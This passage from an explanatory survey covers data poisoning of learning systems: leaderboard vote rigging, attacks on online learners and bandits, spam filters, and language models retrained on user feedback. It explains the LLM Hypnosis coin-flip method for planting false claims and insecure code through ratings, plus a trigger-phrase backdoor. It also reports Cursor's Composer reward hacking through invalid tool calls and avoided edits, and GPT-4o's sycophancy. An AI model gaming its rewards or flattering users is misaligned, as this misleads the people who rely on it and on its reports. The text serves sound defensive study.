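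Vote-based leaderboards for AI models are easier to study because researchers can rerun the ranking. Chatbot Arena, the best known, shows a user two anonymous answers and asks which is better. It converts the votes into ratings, under which a model rated $R_i$ beats one rated $R_j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

Small differences in votes can decide the order of closely matched models. Suppose a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 votes against equally rated opponents. Adding 100 fake wins brings it to 1,600 of 3,100 and raises its rating by about 11 points if the opponents' ratings stay fixed.

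The attacker first has to recognize which model wrote an anonymous answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues did this with more than 95% accuracy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). In an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, they found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences against bots.

Waiting for the target model to appear is slow. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that any one model takes part in only about 1% of comparisons, so the 100 fake wins in the example would require about 10,000 visits. They propose voting in the other comparisons too, because a vote against a close rival lowers that rival's rating, and all the ratings are linked through the models' shared opponents. Using about 1.7 million past votes, they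 found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank.

Both results come from reruns on copies of the data. They show that rigged votes would change the ranking if the site counted them, but not that anyone has rigged the live leaderboard, or how many rigged votes would get past its defences. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on countermeasures, including logins and CAPTCHAs.

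## Feeding false data to models that update continuously

When a service uses online learning, a false example affects the model almost immediately, but later honest examples can undo the damage. Most of the evidence comes from theorems and simulations. The practical cases come from filters that catch spam and fake views.

### One update at a time

The standard method is online gradient descent. When example $z_t$ arrives, the model's parameters $\theta_t$ move a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on that example:

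$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size. Suppose a hypothetical model has one parameter, $\theta$, which is an item's estimated click rate. Let $z$ be 1 for a click and 0 for a view without one. If the loss is half the squared error, each update changes $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta(z-\theta)$. Suppose also that the true rate is 3%, the estimate starts at 3% and $\eta$ is always 0.01. Ten fake clicks in a row raise the estimate to 12.3%. It then falls to 6.4% on average after 100 views by real users, and to 3.1% after 500.

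The order of the data therefore matters more than it usually does when a model trains on a whole dataset at once. Ten fake clicks have a large effect if they come just before the service uses the estimate, but almost none if they come 500 views earlier. The attacker can also watch the estimate and add clicks when it falls. Keeping it near 6% takes about one fake click in every 32 views.

Many learners reduce their step size over time, which changes the best moment to attack. With $\eta_t = 1/t$, the estimate is a plain average, so every example has the same weight. With $\eta_t = 0.25/t$, the tenth example has about 32 times the weight of the thousandth. An attacker should then inject false data early, and the damage takes much longer to fade.

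Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied these effects in binary classifiers. Their attacker knows the entire stream in advance and can alter up to $K$ examples, as long as every feature stays between −1 and 1. The attacker cares only about the final model in the "semi-online" setting, and about the model's errors throughout the stream in the "fully-online" setting. As in Tang and colleagues' later attack on recommenders, the gradient passes back through the training steps, and each later example multiplies it by another factor. In the click-rate model each factor is 0.99, so the effect of the fake clicks fades.

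Wang and Chaudhuri ran their attacks on streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam emails. The attacks on the final model mostly altered examples near the end of the stream when the step size was constant or shrank slowly, and near the beginning when it shrank fast. To cause errors throughout the stream, the best attack overall made some of its changes to the first examples and spread the rest evenly, or in some cases spread all of them evenly. Attacks that ignored the order of the data did worse. Learners with fast-shrinking steps were the most vulnerable, probably because a few early examples largely determined the result. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of many recent models instead of the latest one, but did not test this.

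### Planning several updates ahead

An attacker on a live service can't know what data will arrive next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, give the attacker only the data so far and the current model, and treat the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. At each step the attacker sees the incoming example $z_t$, replaces it with $a_t$ and pays

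$$g_t = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, and the second measures how much the attacker changed the example. The attacker minimizes the sum of both terms over time, giving slightly less weight to later steps. The attacker estimates the distribution of future data from past data, plans the next $h$ steps, carries out only the first, and makes a new plan when the next example arrives.

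In one simulation, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters, which should have settled at −1 and +1, while the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy attack that minimized each step's cost separately. A planned attack reduced it to 1,265, almost as low as the 1,256 of an attacker who knew all the future data. The greedy attack never made a large change because none was worth its immediate cost. The planned attack accepted high costs at the start to move the centres outward, then needed only small corrections to keep them there.

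The pattern held on ten real datasets. The greedy attack was barely better than no attack, and planning 80 steps ahead matched the all-knowing attacker on all seven datasets where computing time allowed it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if the data come from a finite set, the attacker's disadvantage from not knowing the data distribution shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. Unpredictable future data therefore offer little protection.

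However, the attackers in both papers overwrite real examples, while fake users can only add their own. If fake users supply 1% of a service's data, they control only 1% of the updates.

### Bandits

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options, receives feedback on that option only, and uses the feedback to improve later choices. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and researchers call the options "arms". News sites use these algorithms to pick articles, and advertising systems use them to pick ads. The algorithm's choices determine which data it receives, and an attacker can exploit this.

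The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward the algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. If option $i$ has an average reward of $\mu_i$, the best has $\mu^*$, and the algorithm chooses $a_t$ in round $t$, then

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

Suppose item A has a click rate of 5%, and item B has 60 clicks from 2,000 views, or 3%. Every time the service shows B instead of A, it loses 0.02 clicks on average, so 10,000 such mistakes add 200 to its regret.

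Now an attacker adds 43 fake views of B that all end in clicks. B has 103 clicks from 2,043 views, or 5.04%, and a service that always shows the item with the higher estimate switches to B. (With 42 fake views B would have reached only 4.995%.) But honest users now see B and click on it 3% of the time. After $n$ honest views its expected rate is

$$\frac{103 + 0.03n}{2{,}043 + n}$$

which drops below 5% at $n = 43$. It can happen sooner, since 18 views without a click are enough, and the chance that the first 18 honest users all ignore B is 58%. The attacker has bought a few dozen displays.

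Each further fake click keeps B on top for about 47.5 more honest views, so keeping it there for 100,000 views takes about 2,150 fake clicks. Doubling the period roughly doubles the number of fake clicks needed.

An attacker can also get B shown by lowering the service's estimate for A. Suppose A's 5% comes from 100 clicks in 2,000 views. Adding 3,000 fake views without clicks lowers the estimate to 2%. The service then shows B, and because it no longer shows A, it collects no honest data that could correct the mistake. B's estimate stays near its true 3%, so the attacker needs few or no further fake views. If the attacker had used the same 3,000 fake views to promote B, the effect would have worn off after about 140,000 honest views.

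Bandit algorithms guard against this kind of trap by exploring, which means occasionally trying options that look worse. The epsilon-greedy method picks a random option with probability $\epsilon_t$, which usually falls over time. UCB ("upper confidence bound") adds a bonus to each option's average $\hat\mu_i$ and picks the option with the highest total. In the version that the attack papers use, the total is

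$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}}$$

where $N_i$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried option $i$ and $\sigma$ describes how noisy the rewards are. An option that goes untried for long enough eventually gets another turn.

### Steering a bandit cheaply

Exploration brings in some genuine data about A, but the algorithms explore less and less. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that an attacker can cancel the effect of these data with small total changes to the rewards. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, then lowers the reward whenever the algorithm tries anything except the target. He doesn't know the true average rewards, but he knows $\sigma$ and can change a reward by any amount.

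For UCB with $K$ options and $T \ge 2K$ rounds, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the algorithm picks the target in all but

$$(K-1)\left(2 + \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\ln T\right)$$

rounds, where $\Delta_0$ is a safety margin that the attacker chooses. The total change to the rewards also grows only like $\ln T$. With two options, $\Delta_0 = \sigma$ and ten million rounds, the better option gets at most about 147 turns. In a simulation of that length the attack worked even better, and UCB picked the worse option in all but two rounds. Without an attack, it had picked that option 156 times.

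The result for epsilon-greedy is similar if $\epsilon_t$ falls like $1/t$. The bound on how much the attacker has to falsify grows with the total amount of exploration, so a service that always explored in 1% of rounds would force the attacker to keep falsifying data. The service would also keep losing clicks to exploration when nobody was attacking.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives a lower bound on how much an attacker must change rewards to attack UCB successfully, and an attack that nearly matches it. But fake users can't carry out this attack, because they can't change an honest user's response or submit a reward of −3 when the only possible values are click and no click.

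### Attacks that only add fake records

In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) study an attacker without those powers, who can only add records to the algorithm's history. Each record contains an option and a reward within the permitted range. In one respect this attacker is stronger than before, since a fake user can rate any item, including one the algorithm didn't choose.

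The attack drags down the rivals, as in the example with item A. Suppose the fake records push a rival's average at least $3\sigma\delta_0$ below a cautious estimate of the target's. UCB won't try the rival again until its bonus has made up the difference:

$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}} \ge 3\sigma\delta_0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t \ge e^{N_i\delta_0^2}$$

The waiting time grows exponentially with the number of records. With $\delta_0 = 0.2$, 346 records are enough to keep the rival from being selected for a million rounds. Fake records also count toward $N_i$, so they shrink the bonus as well as lowering the average.

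By the resulting theorem, with high probability the algorithm picks the target in all but a number of rounds that grows like $\ln T$, and the number of fake records also grows like $\ln T$. This holds even if the attacker must add the records in small batches with pauses between them. Zeng and colleagues extend the approach to epsilon-greedy and to Thompson sampling, another common bandit algorithm.

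A test of the attack on UCB used ten films from MovieLens and simulated likes and dislikes, with the least popular film as the target. Under the attack, UCB picked that film 99.68% of the time over a million rounds. When the attacker added the same fake records at random times instead, UCB picked it 0.02% of the time.

The theorem's main assumption is hard to meet, though. With the experiment's settings, the lowest permitted reward must be about 5.7 below the target's true average, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues point out that a weaker condition is enough, with a margin that shrinks as the algorithm collects data on the target. But with $\delta_0 = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the margin never falls below 0.3, so the target needs an average reward above 30%. More than 30% of viewers could plausibly like a film, but ordinary click rates are far lower. Lowering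 $\delta_0$ to 0.01 reduces the minimum margin to 0.015, but then the attacker has to wait until each rival has about 138,000 records instead of 346.

The attack also depends on the algorithm receiving genuine data only about the options it chooses. On a real site, people also find items through search or links from friends, and their clicks would dilute the fake records. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that if such data arrive at a steady rate, the amount of fake data the attacker needs may grow in proportion to time, as it does when the attacker promotes B. Their model also leaves out filtering, user identities and personalization.

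### Bandits that tolerate some false data

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, started from click fraud, for example a bot that keeps triggering a rival's ad and never clicks on it. They measure the attack by its corruption

$$C = \sum_{t} \max_a |\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)|$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the honest reward of option $a$ in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t(a)$ the reward after tampering. A thousand rounds in which a bot turns a click into a non-click, or the reverse, make $C = 1{,}000$. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) notes that standard UCB methods can fail completely once $C$ exceeds the order of $\ln T$.

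Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm runs several learners side by side and picks one at random in each round. It rarely picks the cautious ones, so they receive little of the false data. When a cautious learner rules out an option, the faster ones must drop it too.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) presented a simpler algorithm, BARBAR, in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. It works in periods of increasing length. In each period, it tries every option a number of times roughly proportional to $1/\hat\Delta_i^2$, where $\hat\Delta_i$ is the estimated gap between option $i$ and the best one. It never drops an option permanently, and it bases its estimates only on the previous period. In the worked example, item A would therefore keep getting some views, and the fake non-clicks would stop counting after one period.

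In BARBAR, false data in one period can lengthen the next one, which gives bad options more turns. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) repairs this weakness by setting the length of each period in advance and giving the spare turns to the option that currently looks best.

The table compares the corruption term of each regret bound, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the example, $C = 1{,}000$ and nine of the ten items have a click rate 0.02 below that of the best.

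| Algorithm | Regret from corruption | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | $KC\sum_i 1/\Delta_i$ | 4,500,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | $KC$ | 10,000 |
| Hu and Chen | $C$ | 1,000 |

The first figure is more than a service with fewer than 225 million rounds could lose, because each wrong choice loses only 0.02 clicks. The last figure is close to the best possible. Lykouris and colleagues prove that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data must, in some cases, lose an amount proportional to $C$. Somewhat slower methods from 2021 already had a bound of this form, but they solve an optimization problem in every round.

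The omitted constants can be large. With ten items, a million rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, BARBAR's formula requires about 10,600 trials of each item in the first period alone.

These bounds also assume that the attacker commits to the false rewards before knowing which option the algorithm will pick, but a bot sees the ad before deciding whether to click. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker see the choice first and obtains weaker guarantees. If the operator knows a limit on $C$, the regret from corruption is still about $KC$. Without a known limit, the bounds are of order $\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$ or $KC\sqrt{T}$. With $C = 1{,}000$ and ten items, $KC^2$ is ten million. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) extends the analysis of this stronger attacker to problems where the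 honest rewards also change unpredictably.

### What the 2025 certificates guarantee

A certificate is a proven limit on the harm that any attack within stated rules can do. Older certificates against data poisoning covered attackers who alter a dataset once, before training. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) produced what they believe are the first certificates for attackers who watch the model and adapt.

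They assume that each example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability $\epsilon$ and that the attacker must pick it from a restricted set, such as feature vectors of limited length. The attacker may know everything else. Let $h(\theta)$ be the harm when the parameters are $\theta$, and $\theta'$ the parameters after one more update. For any function $\lambda$, the long-run average harm is at most

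$$\max_{\theta,\,z_{\text{adv}}} \Big( \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) + h(\theta) \Big)$$

The bound works because the changes in $\lambda$ cancel out over a long run, leaving only the harm. The hard part is finding a $\lambda$ that makes the bound small.

The click-rate model is simple enough to work out by hand. Here the harm is the estimate itself, so $h(\theta) = \theta$, and we use $\epsilon = 1\%$, a true rate of 3% and a step size of 0.01. With $\lambda(\theta) = 100\,\theta$, an update changes $\lambda$ by $0.01\,z_{\text{adv}} + 0.99 \times 0.03 - \theta$ on average. Adding $h(\theta)$ gives $0.01\,z_{\text{adv}} + 0.0297$, which is at most 0.0397. The estimate therefore can't average more than 3.97% in the long run, however the attacker reacts.

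The guarantee covers the average over time, so it doesn't rule out a temporary spike at the moment that matters to the attacker. It also doesn't cover an attacker who saves up fake clicks and submits them in a burst, because that breaks the assumption of a fixed $\epsilon$.

Bose and colleagues derived certificates for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. On three image datasets, with 1% to 5% of the data false, every attack they tried did less harm than the certified maximum. They also used the certificates to choose step sizes and other settings, and tested the method on a simple model of how people rate chatbot answers. They left neural networks to future work. Certificates for recommenders, which bound the effect of a given number of fake users, use different methods.

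### Filters that learn from their users

Spam filters have faced this problem longer than most systems, because spammers supply much of the data the filters train on. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. Recipients correctly mark them as spam, and the retrained filter then treats those words as signs of spam.

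For example, suppose "invoice" appears in 20 of 1,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 1,000 spam messages. Before smoothing, its spam score is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.020), or 0.09. Twenty attack emails that contain the word, about 1% of the training data, raise the score to 0.52. When the scores of thousands of words rise this way, the filter starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues found in offline tests that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. A narrower attack used words likely to appear in one particular message, so that the filter would block it. One defence they proposed trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects messages that lower its accuracy.

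Spammers have tried the reverse on Gmail, with organized groups reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift the filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts don't show how far the filter moved. Bursztein advises operators to limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of accounts or IP addresses, and to compare each newly trained model with its predecessor before releasing it.

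*The Flourishing Business of Fake YouTube Views* (The New York Times, 2018) reports that at one point in 2013, bots posing as people generated as much traffic on YouTube as real visitors. At that level, a detector that learns normal behaviour from current traffic becomes unreliable. Some employees feared that YouTube's detector would begin to classify bots as real and people as fake, which engineers called "the Inversion". Any certificate also becomes much weaker. With $\epsilon = 50\%$, the limit in the click-rate example rises from 3.97% to 51.5%. YouTube attributed the surge to an attack, and its engineers reduced the fake traffic with fixes.

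## Language models retrained on user feedback

Chatbots and coding assistants also collect training data from their users. An attacker with an ordinary account can choose the prompts and rate the model's answers, but can't edit those answers. The main evidence that prompts and ratings are enough to plant false information comes from offline experiments at MIT. Companies have also described how feedback changed their live models in unwanted ways without any attack.

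### From ratings to rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Each model first learns from a large body of text and from examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores its responses to prompts. Some signals measure whether a response is correct or safe. Others measure whether users like it, and these can come from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

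Other signals are implicit. If a programmer keeps the code an assistant wrote, the operator can treat that as positive feedback, and if the programmer's next message is a complaint, the operator can treat it as negative feedback. A fake user can upvote a false answer, keep a bad edit, or follow the edit with a satisfied reply.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company Cursor retrains Composer, the AI model built into its code editor, on live use. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions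 a day.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These changes are modest, and the model learned most of its skills from other training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built the next version by training Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, further on code and then with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions.

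Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers want. Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

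No user caused either problem. The incidents show that the rules for turning behaviour into rewards can have gaps that the operator finds only after the model has learned to exploit them. Cursor's account doesn't address whether fake users could exploit such gaps.

### Tay and the sycophantic GPT-4o

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began posting similar ones. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack. Many of Tay's worst posts came from users telling it to "repeat after me", though it also produced some offensive replies without that command. It is unclear how much retraining contributed, although people often cite Tay as the classic case of users corrupting a learning system.

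GPT-4o is a better documented case of user feedback shifting a model, and it involved no attack. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI wrote in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

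OpenAI's usual checks didn't detect the update's sycophancy. The update generally did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. It began restoring the previous version on April 28. Because the update combined several changes, it isn't possible to tell from this episode how much the user ratings alone contributed to the sycophancy.

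### LLM Hypnosis

A fake user can upvote a false claim only after the model has made it, so the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to make the claim. In the paper's example, the attacker tries to teach the model about a made-up animal called a wag. The prompt tells the model to flip a coin and reply either that a wag is an animal in the African jungle or that Wag is a dog-walking app. The attacker upvotes the answer about the animal whenever it appears, and can also downvote the other one. A stronger version adds the question "What is Wag?" to the end of the prompt, so that training links the upvoted answer to the question that other users might ask.

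Hilel and colleagues retrain the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single ratings. KTO compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier self. The loss falls when an upvoted answer becomes more likely than it was under the copy, or a downvoted one less likely. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a rating $f$ of 1 or −1, the loss is

$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r - z_0\,]\big), \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

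Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the model and the copy, $z_0$ measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The loss on an upvoted answer starts at 0.5. With the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.1, it falls to 0.44 if training makes the answer ten times as likely and $z_0$ stays at zero.

The coin flip matters because upvoting an answer that the prompt dictates changes the model very little. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. An upvote on the false answer shifts the model's preference by an amount proportional to $1-p$, and the attacker can cast that upvote in a fraction $p$ of attempts. The average shift per attempt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a fair coin but only about 0.01 if the model gives the false answer 99%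 or 1% of the time.

The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples. Of these examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public feedback dataset. The test gave the model a true and a false statement and recorded which one it assigned a higher probability.

| Attacker | False statement preferred |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Ordinary user, coin flip | 51% |
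| Ordinary user, coin flip plus question | 65% |
| Direct access to the training data | 97% |

The last row is an upper bound because its attacker can write the upvoted answers directly. That attacker also succeeded on 93% of open questions, where the model writes its own answer. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

An ordinary user's attack worked much less well on open questions, succeeding in only 16% of cases even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were poisoned. Open questions are the more realistic test, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. In the multiple-choice tests, upvotes changed the model's probabilities, but a change of that size often isn't enough to make the model state the false claim unprompted.

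The model's preferences about code were easier to influence. The attacker upvoted Python code that turned off a security check when contacting a cryptocurrency exchange. In the first version of the paper, after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model preferred the insecure code in 53% of tests, up from at most 3%. The revised version reports 60%.

The training method also makes a large difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), another common method, learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When Hilel and colleagues repeated the basic experiments with DPO, the attack reached no more than 11%. A service's vulnerability may therefore depend on training details that operators seldom publish.

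### Share or number?

One user can't supply 10% of the feedback on a large service. If a training cycle uses a million rated answers, the 200 poisoned examples in the main experiment would make up 0.02% of them, and reaching 10% would take 100,000 poisoned examples. But if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a large service may be no safer than a small one.

Hilel and colleagues' experiment with false financial news gives this reply some support. They added 1,000 poisoned examples to different amounts of ordinary feedback. With 2,000 ordinary examples, Zephyr preferred the false headlines in 85% of tests, compared with 27% without poison. With 10,000 ordinary examples, it preferred them in 73% of tests, compared with 32% without poison. The poisoned share fell from 33% to 9%, yet the attack kept about 70% of its effect. But 9% is still a large share, and the ordinary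 feedback did little to counteract the poison because it came from a dataset Zephyr had already trained on and was unrelated to the headlines. On a live service, other users would also ask about the Federal Reserve, and some would upvote correct answers.

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from a different attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This took 250 poisoned documents at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. With 100 documents, the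 attack failed. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when they fine-tuned already trained models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger.

A fake chatbot user has a harder task than Souly and colleagues' attacker, who writes the training text freely, because the user can only rate what the model produces. The attacker's trigger is also a rare phrase, so no clean examples counteract the backdoor. Someone who wants to change the answer to a common question has to compete with the ratings of everyone else who asks it. Questions about an invented animal or an obscure product are closer to the backdoor case, since few other users mention these things. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the backdoor in their tests, and a service that retrains every few hours trains on plenty of it.

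Theory gives some support to the view that shares matter. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025), which finds that misleading a model through added preference data may take a large poisoned set. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study an attacker who swaps the better and worse answers in up to $K$ of $N$ pairs. In the simplified models they analyse, each swap shifts the training gradient by an amount that the operator can calculate in advance. Their defence removes the $K$ pairs whose swapping would do the most damage, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. They prove that the remaining error in the gradient, including the error from discarding good data, is at most

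$$\frac{4\beta K}{N} + \frac{2\beta K}{N-K}$$

If 200 pairs are swapped, this limit is about 500 times lower in a dataset of a million pairs than in one of 2,000. But the theorem covers models that score answers with a fixed set of features, and a neural network that learns its own features may behave differently. Neither side has a test at the scale of a large service, and Hilel and colleagues' news experiment used at most 11,000 examples.

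### Filters, caps and release tests

Hilel and colleagues did not test any defences. The closest measurements come from research on trolls, which Meta began partly so that its BlenderBot 3 chatbot could keep learning from the public. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to recognize offensive messages, using labels from simulated users. Half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find the trolls, the filter checked how often each user's labels disagreed with predictions from models trained on other parts of the data.

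| Filter | Error, ordinary trolls | Error, "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove every wrong label (ideal) | 8% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped against ordinary trolls, because they misbehave repeatedly. It also helped identify bad messages in a sample of real BlenderBot 3 conversations. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) announced a plan to use such filters before further training. But every filter based on disagreement made things worse against gaslight trolls, who submit only subtle offensive messages and label them all as safe. The data contain no correctly labelled examples of that kind to contradict the trolls' labels. An attacker who upvotes claims about an invented animal benefits from the same lack of contradicting data.

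*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposed having several users rate each message and using a statistical model to infer the correct labels. In experiments, this worked even when most of the raters were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent. Using it for a chatbot would mean showing private conversations to other people. It also might not stop the coin-flip attack, because a model told to pick one of two sentences follows its instructions by picking either, and an honest rater could reasonably approve the response. Operators would do better to look for the attacker's prompts. Hundreds of requests to flip a coin about the same subject are easy to notice, though an attacker could vary the wording.

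Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would force an attacker to use more accounts. If a service used at most five ratings per account in each retraining cycle, an attacker would need 40 accounts to insert 200 poisoned examples in one cycle. Those examples would still affect the model just as much, so the cap's value depends on how hard accounts are to get. The cap would also discard data from the most active honest users.

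Release tests catch only the changes they are designed to detect. The general knowledge test in *LLM Hypnosis* hardly registered the attack, and OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy. CursorBench, one of the tests Cursor runs before each release, uses coding tasks from the company's own engineers' sessions. It could reveal a general decline in quality, but would probably miss a security flaw that appears only when the code contacts one particular website. An operator could add automatic scans for insecure code, or ask the old and new models the same large set of factual questions and investigate any answers that changed. That comparison would work only if the questions covered the attacker's subject, so it could easily miss a false claim about something obscure. No published research has measured how much any of these defenses would reduce the attack's effect on a deployed language model.

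## Detecting fake profiles in rating and click data

Before retraining a recommender, the operator can try to find and remove fake profiles. Most of the detectors below use only the ratings or clicks, but some recent ones use the items' titles and descriptions. Nearly all the evidence about these detectors comes from offline tests, in which researchers add fake users to a public dataset and count how many the detector finds.

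### Deviation, similarity and length

Hiding a fake profile completely is difficult because it needs some unusual features to work. Sundar and colleagues list the features that detectors look for. Fake users rate the same target item, and their ratings of it are far from those of real users. They resemble one another and a large number of real users. Their profiles are also often unusually long. For example, Lam and Riedl's fake users rated every film in the catalogue.

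Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir turned the first feature into a statistic in 2005, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA):

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of items user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s mean rating and $n_i$ is its number of ratings. Dividing by $n_i$ gives more weight to disagreement about obscure items, which are easier to manipulate. These are two made-up profiles, the second from the average template:

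| Profile | Film | Rating | Film's mean | Film's ratings | Deviation / ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | A | 5 | 4.0 | 200 | 0.005 |
| Real | B | 3 | 4.0 | 250 | 0.004 |
| Real | C | 4 | 3.5 | 100 | 0.005 |
| Real | D | 2 | 3.2 | 150 | 0.008 |
| Fake | A | 4 | 4.0 | 200 | 0 |
| Fake | E | 3 | 3.2 | 20 | 0.010 |
| Fake | F | 3 | 2.8 | 10 | 0.020 |
| Fake | Target | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.250 |

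The real user's RDMA is 0.022 / 4, or 0.0055, and the fake user's is 0.28 / 4, or 0.07. Most of the difference comes from the target. A larger attack is harder to detect with RDMA, because 20 fake users would raise the target's mean rating to 4.2 and its number of ratings to 30, lowering each fake user's RDMA to about 0.014.

A simple measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of items two users have both rated divided by the number that at least one of them has rated:

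$$J(u,v) = \frac{|I_u \cap I_v|}{|I_u \cup I_v|}$$

Suppose the user most similar to the real one has rated films A, B and G. They share two of the five films that either has rated, so the index is 0.4. A second fake user from the same template might share only film A and the target with the first, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. The index therefore doesn't expose these two fake users. It would expose a fake user that copied the real user's four films and added the target, since the copy and the original would score 4/5, or 0.8.

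### The principal-component detector

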